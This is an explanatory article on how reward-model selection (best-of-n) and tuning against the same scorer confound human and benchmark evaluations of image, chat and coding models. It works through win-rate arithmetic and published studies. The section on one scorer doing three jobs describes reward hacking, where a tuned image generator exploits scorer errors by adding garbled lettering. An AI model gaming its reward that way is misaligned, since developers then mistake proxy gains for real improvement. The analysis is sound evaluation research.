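# Judging AI models on outputs chosen by their own reward model

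## How a scorer comes between a model and its judges

A generative model, or generator, produces text, images, speech or code in response to a prompt. Developers often tune a generator on human preferences. They collect people's choices between outputs and use them to fit a scorer, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number meant to predict human approval. The usual kind of scorer is called a reward model. The developers then adjust the generator so that its outputs get higher scores. To find out whether the tuning worked, they show people outputs from the old and new generators and count which they prefer.

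Generation is partly random, so a model can give a different output each time it runs on the same prompt. In many studies, the developers generate several outputs per prompt, rate them with a scorer, and show the judges only the one with the highest score. If they also tuned the model against the same scorer, a win for the tuned model may come from the tuning, the selection, or both.

### One study from start to finish

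In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) carried out the whole sequence with images. Their base generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model.

They first collected preferences by having annotators rank four to nine images from best to worst for each of 8,878 prompts that real users had typed. A ranking of k images contains up to k(k−1)/2 pairs, and the rankings yielded 136,892 pairs in total.

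The ImageReward paper then fitted a scorer of the same name to those pairs. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices. If r(x, c) is the score of image x under prompt c, the probability that a person prefers image A to image B is σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The result is a compressed and imperfect estimate of the preferences of particular annotators looking at particular images.

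The common method for tuning the generator is reinforcement learning, which raises its average score while penalizing drift from the base model. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the goal as the expected value of the score r minus β times a measure of that drift, so a larger β keeps the tuned generator closer to the base model. Xu and colleagues used a more direct method. Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it step by step, in their case over 40 steps. Their method stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there, scores the prediction, and uses that score to correct the generator's weights directly.

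There are two generators, base and tuned, and two ways to get an image from each. A single draw takes one output at random. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. Xu and colleagues use a version they label "Bo64", which keeps the top-scoring of 64 images per prompt. Best-of-n is also called reranking and, loosely, rejection sampling. The loose usage causes confusion because rejection sampling, strictly speaking, is a training method. Lambert (2026) distinguishes the two in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the generator on the selected outputs, whereas best-of-n selects an output at the time of use and leaves the generator unchanged.

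In the last step, judges compare the outputs. In the cleanest design, each judge sees two outputs for the same prompt, one from each system, without knowing which system made which. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank images from several generators together, and these rankings can also be broken down into pairs. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer one system. Ties usually count as half a win, though some papers drop them, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) does. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for using win rate. It sets two consistency conditions for any evaluation based on paired preferences and proves that only a form of win rate meets both.

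A win rate describes the outputs that the judges saw and does not show how many others the scorer discarded. For the human comparison of their tuned generators, Xu and colleagues refer to a protocol from earlier in the same paper, in which each model makes ten images per prompt and the best one goes to the annotators. The description does not say whether a person or a scorer chose the best image.

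### Three jobs for one scorer

A scorer can do three jobs. As a training target, it supplies the number that tuning pushes up. As a selector, its scores determine which of several finished outputs is kept. As an evaluation metric, its average score is used in place of the judges' verdict. Xu and colleagues recommend ImageReward for all three.

Problems arise when one scorer has more than one role, such as training target and evaluation metric. Tuning a model against a scorer increases whatever the scorer rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. This can lead to reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true goal and doing worse on that goal as a result. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes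 a typical case, in which a tuned image generator wrote garbled lettering onto objects when the prompt had asked for no text. A developer who evaluates the model only with the scorer it was trained on may mistake such a change for progress.

Using the same scorer to select outputs and measure their quality also inflates scores in a simpler way, without any training. Suppose its scores were pure noise, following a standard normal distribution and unrelated to quality. A single draw would score 0 on average and the best of ten about 1.54, but people looking at the images would notice no difference. Real scorers are better than noise, but luck still raises their winning scores on average.

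Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call both problems metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, their paper on machine translation. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among outputs at test time, and indirect when it affects the generator's weights through training data or tuning. They also warn that evaluating with a different metric may not solve the problem, since metrics built on similar data and designs tend to share errors.

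Researchers can keep selection, training and evaluation separate. Su and colleagues use their reward model to select outputs in one set of experiments and as a training target in another, and measure the results of both with a separate benchmark that checks whether an image contains the objects, colours and counts in the prompt.

In the remaining pairing, the scorer is both the training target and the selector, and people judge the outputs. This is much better than letting the scorer grade itself, because a selected output wins only if people prefer it. But if the scorer overrates some flaw, tuning can make that flaw more common, and the same scorer is unlikely to filter it out. People are also judging the combined effect of tuning and selection, rather than either one separately. If the scorer does the judging as well, there is no outside evidence at any stage.

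### Four conditions and six comparisons

A base model and a tuned model, each sampled with either a single draw or best-of-n, give four conditions. The training effect is the change in judged quality that tuning causes when the sampling method stays fixed. The selection effect is the change that switching from a single draw to best-of-n causes when the model stays fixed. These effects may not be additive, and the interaction is the difference between the training effect under best-of-n and the training effect with a single draw.

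Suppose, as an invented example, that every image is either good or bad, and that judges always prefer a good image to a bad one and call any other pair a tie. The base generator makes a good image 20% of the time and the tuned one 40% of the time. The scorer is perfect, so it picks a good image whenever at least one of the four drawn is good. Best-of-4 then produces a good image 59% of the time from the base generator (1 − 0.8⁴) and 87% of the time from the tuned one (1 − 0.6⁴). If ties count as half a win, the tuned generator's win rate is 50% plus half the gap between the two generators' shares of good images.

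| Comparison | What it estimates | Win rate of the first in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, single draw, against base, single draw | Training effect without selection | 60% |
| Tuned, best-of-4, against base, best-of-4 | Training effect with selection | 64% |
| Base, best-of-4, against base, single draw | Selection effect on the base generator | 70% |
| Tuned, best-of-4, against tuned, single draw | Selection effect on the tuned generator | 74% |
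| Tuned, single draw, against base, best-of-4 | Training effect minus selection effect: whether tuning or picking gains more | 40% |
| Tuned, best-of-4, against base, single draw | Training effect, selection effect and interaction together | 84% |

The last row needs care because a study that compares selected outputs of the tuned model with plain outputs of the base model would report a win rate of 84%, while tuning alone would give 60%. The share of good images differs by 67 percentage points in that row, of which 20 come from training, 39 from selection on the base generator, and 8 from the interaction between them. If tuning had done nothing, so that the "tuned" generator also made good images 20% of the time, it would still win 70% of these comparisons, and its advantage would come entirely from selection.

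The interaction can also change sign. With ten draws instead of four, the selected images are good 89% of the time for the base generator and 99% for the tuned one. Training then adds only 10 points with selection, half of what it adds without, because the scorer can nearly always find a good image from either generator. But the mixed comparison rises to 90%. The same two generators can therefore look closer or further apart depending on n and on which conditions the judges compare.

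(The rule for ties matters as well. In the first row 56% of the comparisons are ties, and dropping them would turn the 60% into 73%.)

Quality comes in degrees and real scorers miss good outputs, so actual win rates do not divide this neatly, but the table's middle column still holds. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues have annotators rank images from the base generator, the base generator with best-of-64, and the tuned generator. They omit the fourth condition, the tuned generator with best-of-64, so the interaction between tuning and selection remains unknown.

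### Other kinds of choosing

Best-of-n selection is easy to confuse with other choices that developers make before the judges see anything.

The most familiar way to select outputs is to cherry-pick them by hand. A researcher looks through many outputs and puts the most attractive ones in the paper. The researcher follows no fixed rule and often doesn't record how many outputs were discarded, and nobody else can repeat the selection. A scorer applies one rule to every prompt, and anyone with the scorer, the generator and the number of outputs sampled per prompt (n) can run the procedure again. A developer can also build the scorer into a product so that users get the selected outputs too, which is hardly possible when a person makes the selection.

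Developers can also choose sampling settings, such as an image generator's guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, or a language model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. Changing such a setting changes the whole range of outputs that the generator tends to produce, but one output taken at random under the new setting is still a single draw. If developers search for the best setting for their own model and leave the rival on its default, the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the settings, much as the last row of the table mixes tuning with selection. Xu and colleagues fixed the guidance scale at 7.5 for every generator in the human comparison of tuning methods, and Ban and colleagues likewise held the settings constant when they compared their tuned version of one model with its base. Another problem arises if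 developers pick a setting by its test result and then report that same result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a winner's curse, because the winning configuration owes its place partly to luck and its reported score therefore tends to be too high.

Choosing which model version to submit can also inflate its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that entered several private variants of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous models, and then published only the one that scored highest. The paper calls this a "best-of-N strategy", where N is the number of models, not outputs. Each variant's measured score is its true strength plus random error from the finite number of votes, so the expected maximum of several scores is higher than the expected score of one, even if the variants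 are identical.

Best-of-n selection of outputs differs from this in its timing. A scorer picks an output before the judges vote, so luck in their votes cannot influence the pick, and a gain in the win rate can reflect outputs that people really like better. A company that picks a version by its votes does so after the voting, so part of its lead should vanish in a fresh round. One study can include both kinds of choice, or more. Ban and colleagues saved five versions of the generator during each training run and reported the one that did best with an AI judge on 1,000 prompts. They then took two of their tuned versions of one model to the leaderboard for new votes by people.

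## How much selection adds without any training

Images that a scorer picks from a base generator's output can beat images picked at random from the same generator. Two text-to-image studies from 2023 measured this advantage and the gain from tuning the same generator. Both used early versions of Stable Diffusion, so their figures do not describe current systems, but they are still useful because people judged the images.

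### Selection against tuning in ImageReward

In their appendix test, Xu and colleagues had annotators rank images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 together with selected images and images from tuned versions. On real user prompts, the best-of-64 images beat the base model's images 73.33% of the time, while images from the generator tuned against ImageReward did so 58.38% of the time. Two equal systems would score 50%, so selection gained about 23 points and tuning about 8. Results were nearly the same on prompts from a benchmark designed to be difficult, with 74.42% for selection and 58.67% for tuning.

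The same test used two other scorers trained on human preferences, HPS and PickScore, each once as a selector and once as a training target. With all three scorers, picking from 64 images won 14 to 15 points more than tuning did.

The paper gives no margin of error for these rates, but its win counts are enough for a rough estimate. The base model won 399 comparisons against six rivals, which is consistent with about 180 comparisons per rival. If those comparisons were independent, the margin is about plus or minus 7 points for the tuning figure and 6 for the selection figure. So tuning may have added anywhere from almost nothing to 16 points. In a larger test in the main paper, the tuned generator won 58.79% of what looks like about 380 comparisons with the base model, which supports the middle of that range.

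### Who picked the images

What these rates measure depends on how the images shown to annotators were chosen. The selection rule is explicit for the best-of-64 images but less clear for the base and tuned generators.

The paper calls its human evaluation of tuned models "consistent with" an earlier comparison of six generators, including DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. In that comparison, mentioned in the previous section, the researchers did the annotating themselves on 100 prompts, judging only the best of ten images for each prompt. The paper doesn't say who or what chose the best image; it could have been a researcher or ImageReward. The automatic scores printed beside the human ranking are averages over all 1,000 images per generator, including those the annotators didn't judge.

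"Consistent with" could refer to the whole procedure or only to the ranking, and the rest of the sentence mentions only the ranking ("humans sorting multiple images under a prompt"). If annotators saw single draws, 58% is the effect of training without selection. If they saw the best of ten from both generators, it is the effect of training with selection, and its size depends on who picked the images. Either way, both generators were treated the same, so the figure would not mix the effect of training with that of selection.

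The baseline matters more for the 73.33% figure. If each of the base model's images was the best of ten, the test compared best-of-64 with best-of-10 and understated how much selection improves on a single draw.

Two details suggest that the appendix test used unselected images. The paper presents tuning as a way to get good images in "single or very few trials", which fits a test of single images. The base model's average ImageReward score in the appendix is 0.11, close to the 0.13 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged over its unselected images in the earlier comparison. If ImageReward had picked the best of ten images, the average should have been well above that. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers may again have scored one set of images and shown people another.

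### Four images kept out of sixteen

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and much simpler prompts, which asked for objects in a given number, colour or setting ("two green dogs on the table"). People labelled about 27,000 images as good or bad matches to their prompts, and the researchers trained a scorer to predict the labels. They then tuned the generator, giving more weight to images with higher scores.

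For selection, they drew 16 images per prompt from the base generator and kept the four highest-scoring ones. Judges compared sets of images for 120 prompts, half of them about objects absent from the labelled data. Nine people judged each pair of sets, separately for alignment (how well the images match the prompt) and fidelity (how good they look), and could call a tie. The percentages below are the share of comparisons in which at least seven of the nine voted for the same side, so they are not win rates.

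| Comparison | Alignment | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Selected base images against random base images | 46% for selected | No loss from selection |
| Tuned against base, no selection | 50% for tuned | 10% for tuned, 15% for base |
| Tuned without selection against selected base images | 20% for tuned, 10% for selected | 3% for tuned, 20% for selected |

Selection and tuning improved alignment by almost the same amount. In direct comparisons between the two, tuning came out slightly ahead, though 70% of the comparisons had no seven-vote majority. On fidelity, tuned images did slightly worse than the plain base images and clearly worse than the selected ones. Lee and colleagues suggest three causes: their labellers had attended mainly to alignment, the labelled images lacked variety, and the tuning used only a small part of the original training data. They also saw oversaturated colours and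 duplicated objects in some tuned images.

A single overall preference would have hidden this split. The base generator with selection is a different baseline from the base generator alone, and a tuned model can beat it on one quality while losing on another. The study notes that the same selection could be applied to the tuned model but reports no test of that, so the fourth condition is missing here too.

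Tuning did better relative to selection here than in ImageReward, partly because the selection was milder. If scores are normally distributed, the top four of 16 images average 1.20 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as best-of-5, while the best of 64 averages 2.34.

### The arithmetic of best-of-n

A simple model shows where such numbers come from and lets results at different values of n be compared.

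Suppose first that the scorer is perfect, judges make no mistakes, and no two images are equally good. Put the n candidates and one independent draw from the same generator into a single pool. Each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to be the best. The independent draw is the best one time in n + 1, and in every other case the winner is among the candidates and the scorer finds it. Best-of-n therefore wins with probability n/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of quality. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time and best-of-64 wins 98%. (The example with good and bad images in the previous section gave best-of-4 only 70%, because it allowed ties.)

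Real scorers are imperfect. Suppose that, for a given prompt, quality and score both follow normal distributions, each measured in its own standard deviations, and that their correlation is r. An image whose score is s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality r × s above average. Selection picks the image with the highest score, so

expected gain in quality = r × mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 64 it is about 2.34.

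Comparing the selected image with an independent draw turns the gain into a win rate. The difference between their qualities has a standard deviation of about √2, so the win rate is roughly Φ(r × mₙ / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The human win rate of 73.33% corresponds to a gain of about 0.88 standard deviations, and dividing that by 2.34 gives an estimate of r = 0.38. A fuller calculation, which accounts for selected images varying slightly less in quality than random ones, gives 0.37, the value used in the table.

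| n | Expected maximum of n normal draws | Win rate, perfect scorer and judges | Win rate, r = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% | 59% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 61% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% | 66% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 68% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 98% | 73% |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from one image to ten gains 16 points, and the next 54 images gain another 7.

Inconsistency among the judges also lowers r. If two people often disagree about the same pair of images, even a perfect scorer loses many comparisons. Annotators in the ImageReward study agreed on only 65.3% of pairs. If their disagreements are independent noise, a perfect scorer would win 89% of the time at n = 64 instead of 98%. ImageReward's correlation with the part of quality on which the annotators agree would then be about 0.54.

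The protocol is unclear, but the base model's images were probably single draws. If they had been ImageReward's best of ten, the statistical model would require an r of about 0.80 for best-of-64 to win 73.33% of the time. That seems too high for a scorer that matched people's choices on 65.14% of test pairs.

### Tuning expressed as a number of draws

If tuning raises the quality of every image by a fixed amount and leaves the spread unchanged, a win rate of 58.38% means a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Selection at r = 0.37 gives the same gain when mₙ is about 0.81, just under its value for three draws. A user of the untuned generator could therefore roughly match the tuning by drawing three images and keeping the one ImageReward scores highest.

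This equivalence is loose because of sampling error. The margin of error around the tuning result alone runs from barely more than one draw to about best-of-10. The equivalence also holds only for one scorer, one generator and one group of judges, and the same n may help another generator more or less.

The same calculation works for the other two scorers in the test. Pair accuracy gives a second estimate of r, because in this model a scorer agrees with a judge on a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

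| Scorer | Best-of-64 win rate | r from selection | Pair accuracy | r from pair accuracy | Tuned win rate | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.24% | 0.27 | 60.79% | 0.33 | 52.86% | Below 2 |
| PickScore | 72.16% | 0.35 | 62.78% | 0.39 | 56.91% | Between 2 and 3 |
| ImageReward | 73.33% | 0.37 | 65.14% | 0.46 | 58.38% | About 3 |

The two methods rank the scorers in the same order, which supports the model, but pair accuracy gives the higher r every time. This may be because the test pairs came from annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers, or because scorers are less reliable among their own top choices than on ordinary pairs. If r were 0.46, best-of-64 should have won about 79% of the time.

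Another result from Xu and colleagues implies an even higher r, about 0.65. They used scorers to choose the top three images from pools of 9, 25 or 64 in a public collection of user-made images, and ImageReward's choices beat random ones 77.1% of the time. Users may have made those images with different settings as well as different random noise, which would create larger differences in quality for a scorer to detect. So r depends on the pool of images as well as on the scorer.

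The gain from selection also depends on the prompts. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared ImageReward's scores with human labels on 50 images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The rank correlation was 0.36 on 100 mixed prompts, close to the 0.37 above. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the labels covered only the match to the prompt and came in a few coarse grades, which tends to lower a correlation. The variation between types of prompt is more informative. The correlation was 0.21 on prompts that asked for a number of objects and 0.54 on prompts that combined two different objects. With those values, the model gives best-of-64 a win rate of about 64% on the counting prompts and a little over 80% on the combinations.

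All of these conversions assume that quality and score are normally distributed, the draws are independent, r is the same for every prompt in the test, and judges are equally noisy about both images. Most importantly, they assume that r stays constant across the whole range of scores. If r is positive and constant, more draws always help, because mₙ keeps rising.

That last assumption fails when n is large enough. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer grade-school mathematics problems and used a reward model to pick among up to 512 answers. Accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Kim and colleagues show image examples in which a scorer's picks got worse as the pool grew from 16 to 256. An r estimated at n = 64 averages over everything that happens up to that point. It is reasonably safe for converting to a smaller n, such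 as best-of-3, but unsafe for predicting the result of 500 draws.

### Whether the proportions still hold

In ImageReward, selecting from 64 images produced nearly three times the gain that tuning did. The ratio is different in newer work, though the best comparison there uses an automatic benchmark instead of human judges.

In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report results for a base and a tuned generator, each with a single draw and with best-of-n. Their generator, Show-o, builds an image out of discrete tokens, much as a language model builds text. Their scorer is a vision-language model fine-tuned on 288,000 labelled images to predict whether an image matches its prompt. They tuned the generator with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse images and needs no separate scorer during training. The first round used pairs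 from the scorer's training data, and the second used new images from the tuned generator. The benchmark, GenEval, tests whether images show the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions.

| Generator | Single draw | Best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Selection added 0.10 to the base generator, about as much as one round of DPO tuning, which added 0.12 and reached 0.62. Together they added 0.19, slightly less than the 0.22 expected from adding their separate gains, so the interaction was −0.03.

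The smaller n does not explain the change from 2023. Going from 20 draws to 64 raises mₙ by only a quarter, which would lift the selection gain from 0.10 to perhaps 0.13. More effective tuning is a likelier reason. Both the scorer and the DPO pairs also came from prompts built on GenEval's templates (with the test prompts removed), so both methods were fitted to this kind of test. The ratio might differ again if images were judged by people's general preferences.

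The gain from tuning also depends heavily on the scorer, so there is no fixed ratio between it and the gain from selection. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev against a scorer that writes a critique before giving its marks, and raised the generator's score on a text-to-image benchmark from 60.97 to 70.34. Tuning the same generator against a scorer that outputs only a number changed the benchmark score by less than two points.

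Wang and colleagues also used their scorer without training, not to select images but to criticize a finished image and suggest a better prompt for a second attempt. On an image-editing benchmark, the generator Flux.1 Kontext scored 3.52 before any change, 3.84 after tuning and 4.01 with this loop. The paper's abstract presents the loop as a rival to tuning, but its discussion describes the 4.01 as the loop applied to the tuned model. If the discussion is right, the loop adds to the gain from tuning, but the figures don't show which of the two gains more. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also uses a scorer both for tuning and at test time, but its test-time scorer discards unpromising images while they are still forming. Neither method measures what best-of-n would gain.

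The results of Guo and colleagues also differ widely between tasks, which their overall scores don't show. On counting, selection raised the base generator's score from 0.49 to 0.65, while tuning raised it only to 0.53. On placing objects in the right position, selection raised the score from 0.11 to 0.25 and tuning raised it to 0.40. Selection can only choose among images the generator already makes, but a lack of correct images may not be why it gained less than tuning on position. If every prompt had an 11% chance of a correct image, 20 draws would contain at least one for 90% of prompts. Either the scorer missed most of the correct images, or a few easy prompts produced nearly all of them. A better scorer would help in the first case, but in the second, more of the gain would have to come from training.

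## The case for judging what the system would deliver

Selection can improve a generator's output as much as tuning does, so a developer has good reason to build selection into a product. Users would then never see the discarded outputs. Some researchers therefore treat the generator and the scorer as one system and show judges only what it would deliver.

### Selection as part of the generator

To get finished images or replies from a trained network, developers also have to decide how to sample from it and what to do with the samples. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for Parti, an image generator from Google. At each sampling step, Parti makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. A separate decoder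 turns the result into pixels, and a scorer then picks one of 16 candidates. If judges should see the effects of the guidance and the decoder, it is hard to say why they shouldn't also see the effect of the scorer's choice.

The mathematics of best-of-n supports this view. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces output y, and let F(y) be the share of its outputs that score lower than y. Best-of-n delivers y when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Ignoring ties, the probability is

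n × p(y) × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

When the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 16 draws, an output that scores higher than 99% of the AI model's outputs is about 14 times as likely as in a single draw, and an output with the median score is about 2,000 times less likely. The selected output is therefore a single draw from a different distribution than the AI model's own.

Tuning with a drift penalty is meant to have a similar effect to selecting outputs by score. If developers measure drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard choice, the ideal tuned generator produces y with a probability proportional to p(y) × e^(s(y)/β), where p(y) is the base generator's probability of producing y, s(y) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Both methods start from the base generator's outputs and shift probability towards those that score well. Tuning stores the shift in the generator's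 weights, while selection repeats it for every prompt. A user who receives one output can't tell which method produced it.

For example, if a chatbot drafts a harmful reply and a safety filter discards it, the reply harms nobody. Developers may want to know how often the generator writes such drafts, but users' exposure depends on which replies pass the filter.

Two papers come close to stating this view outright. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that the first reply the chatbot produces matters most in a conversation. Yu and colleagues describe a "single shot interaction" as one in which the user gets the model's most highly ranked image, so they count the selection as part of the single shot.

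### Four systems judged with their selectors

Adiwardana and colleagues built the chatbot Meena at Google, where Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, later presented its successor. Parti's best-known predecessor was OpenAI's DALL-E, which Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, tested in the same way. (OpenAI also judged WebGPT, which answers questions by browsing the web, on selected answers.)

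| System | n | Selector | Opponent and its treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 512 | CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well an image fits a caption | DF-GAN, one image per caption, no selection mentioned | DALL-E won 90.0% on realism, 93.3% on fit to the caption |
| Parti | 16 | CoCa, a Google model trained on the same data as Parti | XMC-GAN, using images that already existed | Parti won 91.7% on realism, 90.5% on fit |
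| Meena, base version | 20 | Meena's own probability for each reply | Mitsuku as a public web app, Cleverbot through its programming interface, DialoGPT without its reranker | 72% for Meena, 56% for Mitsuku and Cleverbot, 48% for DialoGPT |
| LaMDA | Not given | A safety filter, then LaMDA's own quality ratings | Untuned LaMDA, best of 16 by probability and length | Helpful replies: 65% against 18% in one role, 57% against 31% in another |

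The image results give the percentage of captions for which at least three of five judges chose the system. These percentages tend to be higher than the win rates in earlier sections. If judges vote independently, a system needs about 75% of the individual votes to win a majority on 90% of captions.

The DALL-E study did not have people compare selected images with unselected ones, so how much CLIP contributed to the 90% is unknown. The only evidence comes from automatic measures such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The scores improved clearly as CLIP chose from more images, up to about 32, and more slowly after that. By those measures, a system that chose from 32 images would have been nearly as good as the one people judged.

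DF-GAN had its own advantage over DALL-E because its developers had trained it on MS-COCO, the collection of captioned photographs that supplied the test captions. DALL-E had not been trained on those captions. XMC-GAN had the same advantage over Parti.

Yu and colleagues also compared Parti with selection alone, using a scorer that searched about four billion training images for the closest match to each prompt. On MS-COCO captions, judges found these real images more realistic than Parti's (54.8% to 45.2%) but thought Parti's fitted the captions better (55.2% to 44.8%). On a harder set of 1,600 prompts written for the paper, judges preferred Parti's images for both realism (63.2%) and fit (75.9%). The collection held no matching image for many of these prompts, and selecting from even a very large number of candidates can't replace a generator that can make one.

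Judges marked each of Meena's replies as sensible or not and specific or not, and the score is the average of the two percentages. Adiwardana and colleagues varied n, the number of candidate replies, so the effect of selection can be estimated. On a fixed set of conversations, choosing from 20 candidates scored about 10 points higher than taking a single reply. With 400 candidates, the chosen replies were less sensible than with 20, so choosing by the model's own probability works poorly when n is too large.

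The full version of Meena scored 79%, 23 points above the best rivals. About 10 of those points come from ranking 20 candidates, another 5 from a filter that removes replies repeating earlier turns, and 2 from a change in sampling settings. That leaves the generator with a lead of roughly 6 points when it draws a single reply. This is only an estimate because it combines fixed and live conversations, but it suggests that Meena would still have won without selection, by a much smaller margin.

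Adiwardana and colleagues tested the rival system DialoGPT without a reranker because its developers had not released theirs. DialoGPT's 48% is therefore a poor guide to what its developers would have delivered. The researchers tested Mitsuku, another rival, on its website, which did not run the version that had won competitions.

LaMDA's generator and selector are hard to separate because Thoppilan and colleagues trained one network both to write replies and to rate them. It drops replies that it rates as unsafe and ranks the rest by a weighted sum, in which sensibleness counts three times as much as specificity or interestingness. They also used these ratings to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, and then tuned the generator on those.

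The untuned model in the comparison also had a selector, but a weaker one. LaMDA's advantage combines better writing, better ratings from its selector and access to search tools, and the helpfulness scores do not separate these effects. The scores may still be enough for someone choosing a chatbot, but they can't show whether tuning improved the replies LaMDA writes.

### Coding scores with an internal scoring model

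Coding benchmarks use tests instead of human judges, but developers still have to decide whether to submit a single attempt or one selected from several. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, and hidden tests check whether a model's patch resolves each one.

Anthropic reported two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it released the model in 2025. The model resolved 77.2% of issues with one attempt each, averaged over ten runs. For the second score, 82.0%, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. It did not use the hidden tests to choose, so the gain reflects better patches. Anthropic did not state how many attempts it ran, or whether it had also used the scoring model to train Claude.

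Beebom's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* reports that Anthropic had published similar pairs of scores for the Claude 4 models earlier that year.

| Model | One attempt | Parallel attempts with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

The two Sonnet models cover all four conditions from the first section, with the older model in place of the base model and the newer one in place of the tuned model. The newer model leads by 4.5 points with one attempt each and by 1.8 points with selection on both sides, so the interaction is −2.7 points. The newer model with selection leads the older one without it by 9.3 points, but the older model with selection also beats the newer one without it. These differences are rough, because 1.8 points is only nine issues and Anthropic may have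 changed the number of attempts or the scorer between releases.

Newer models have beaten all of these scores. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 2026, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol just behind. All three ran in the same simple agent program. Selecting among a model's outputs could add at most three points to the leading score.

### Whether users get the selection

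The argument for judging the whole system assumes that users will receive selected outputs. Meena's live test came close to that, because judges chatted with the model while it ranked candidates for every reply. Parti and LaMDA were further from being products, so claims about what their users would get were forecasts. Yu and colleagues wrote that they could not release Parti to the public, and Thoppilan and colleagues called LaMDA "just a recipe" for later versions.

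Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using a learned scoring model and as much computation as 256 separate answers. The post also says that users would not get this kind of parallel computation, which "isn't available in our newly-deployed model".

A defender can reply that research should measure what a system can do, and that products may later offer the same performance. Customers can also run several attempts themselves and discard patches that fail the visible tests, but they may gain less because they can't use Anthropic's internal scorer. The reply is more convincing when the developer also publishes the result for a single attempt, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. That score, 77.2%, was the relevant one for most customers, who send one request at a time.

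### Who pays for the extra draws

Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 images for each one that the judges saw. They disclosed the number but did not account for the extra computation. Yu and colleagues describe reranking a small set as "computationally cheap", which is fair for the scoring step, but generating 16 images still takes about 16 times as much computation as generating one.

Comparing systems at equal n does not equalize the cost either. With 16 images drawn from each, judges preferred Parti's 20-billion-parameter version to its 3-billion-parameter version 56.8% of the time on realism and 62.7% on fit. If the cost per image is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model could have drawn about 107 images for the same money, and the gap might have been narrower.

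Defenders of the system view reply, reasonably, that evaluations seldom count the cost of training either. DALL-E, for example, was not marked down for its 12 billion parameters or its 250 million training images. But a developer pays for training once and for selection with every request, so the cost of selection grows with use. Still, parallel attempts need not take longer than one, as Anthropic points out, and a customer who badly needs a correct answer may be happy to pay for many.

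Whether selection is worth the extra attempts depends on n, the number of attempts per issue. Sonnet 4.5 resolved 24 more issues with selection than without. If Anthropic made ten attempts per issue, each additional success took nearly 190 extra attempts. If it made three, each took about 42. Readers can't tell which is closer, because Anthropic did not publish the number. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published the number for its coding system CodeMonkeys, which makes ten candidate patches per issue, uses model-written tests to narrow them to three, and then runs a final selection step.

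Some leaderboards go further and show the cost next to the score. Vals AI lists $1.29 and just under ten minutes per issue for Claude Opus 5. Princeton's HAL leaderboard, on its page *Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025)*, gives the total cost of each run and marks the results with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost. A system that makes many attempts can still rank first, but readers can see how much it cost to run.

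### Whether the claim is about the system or the weights

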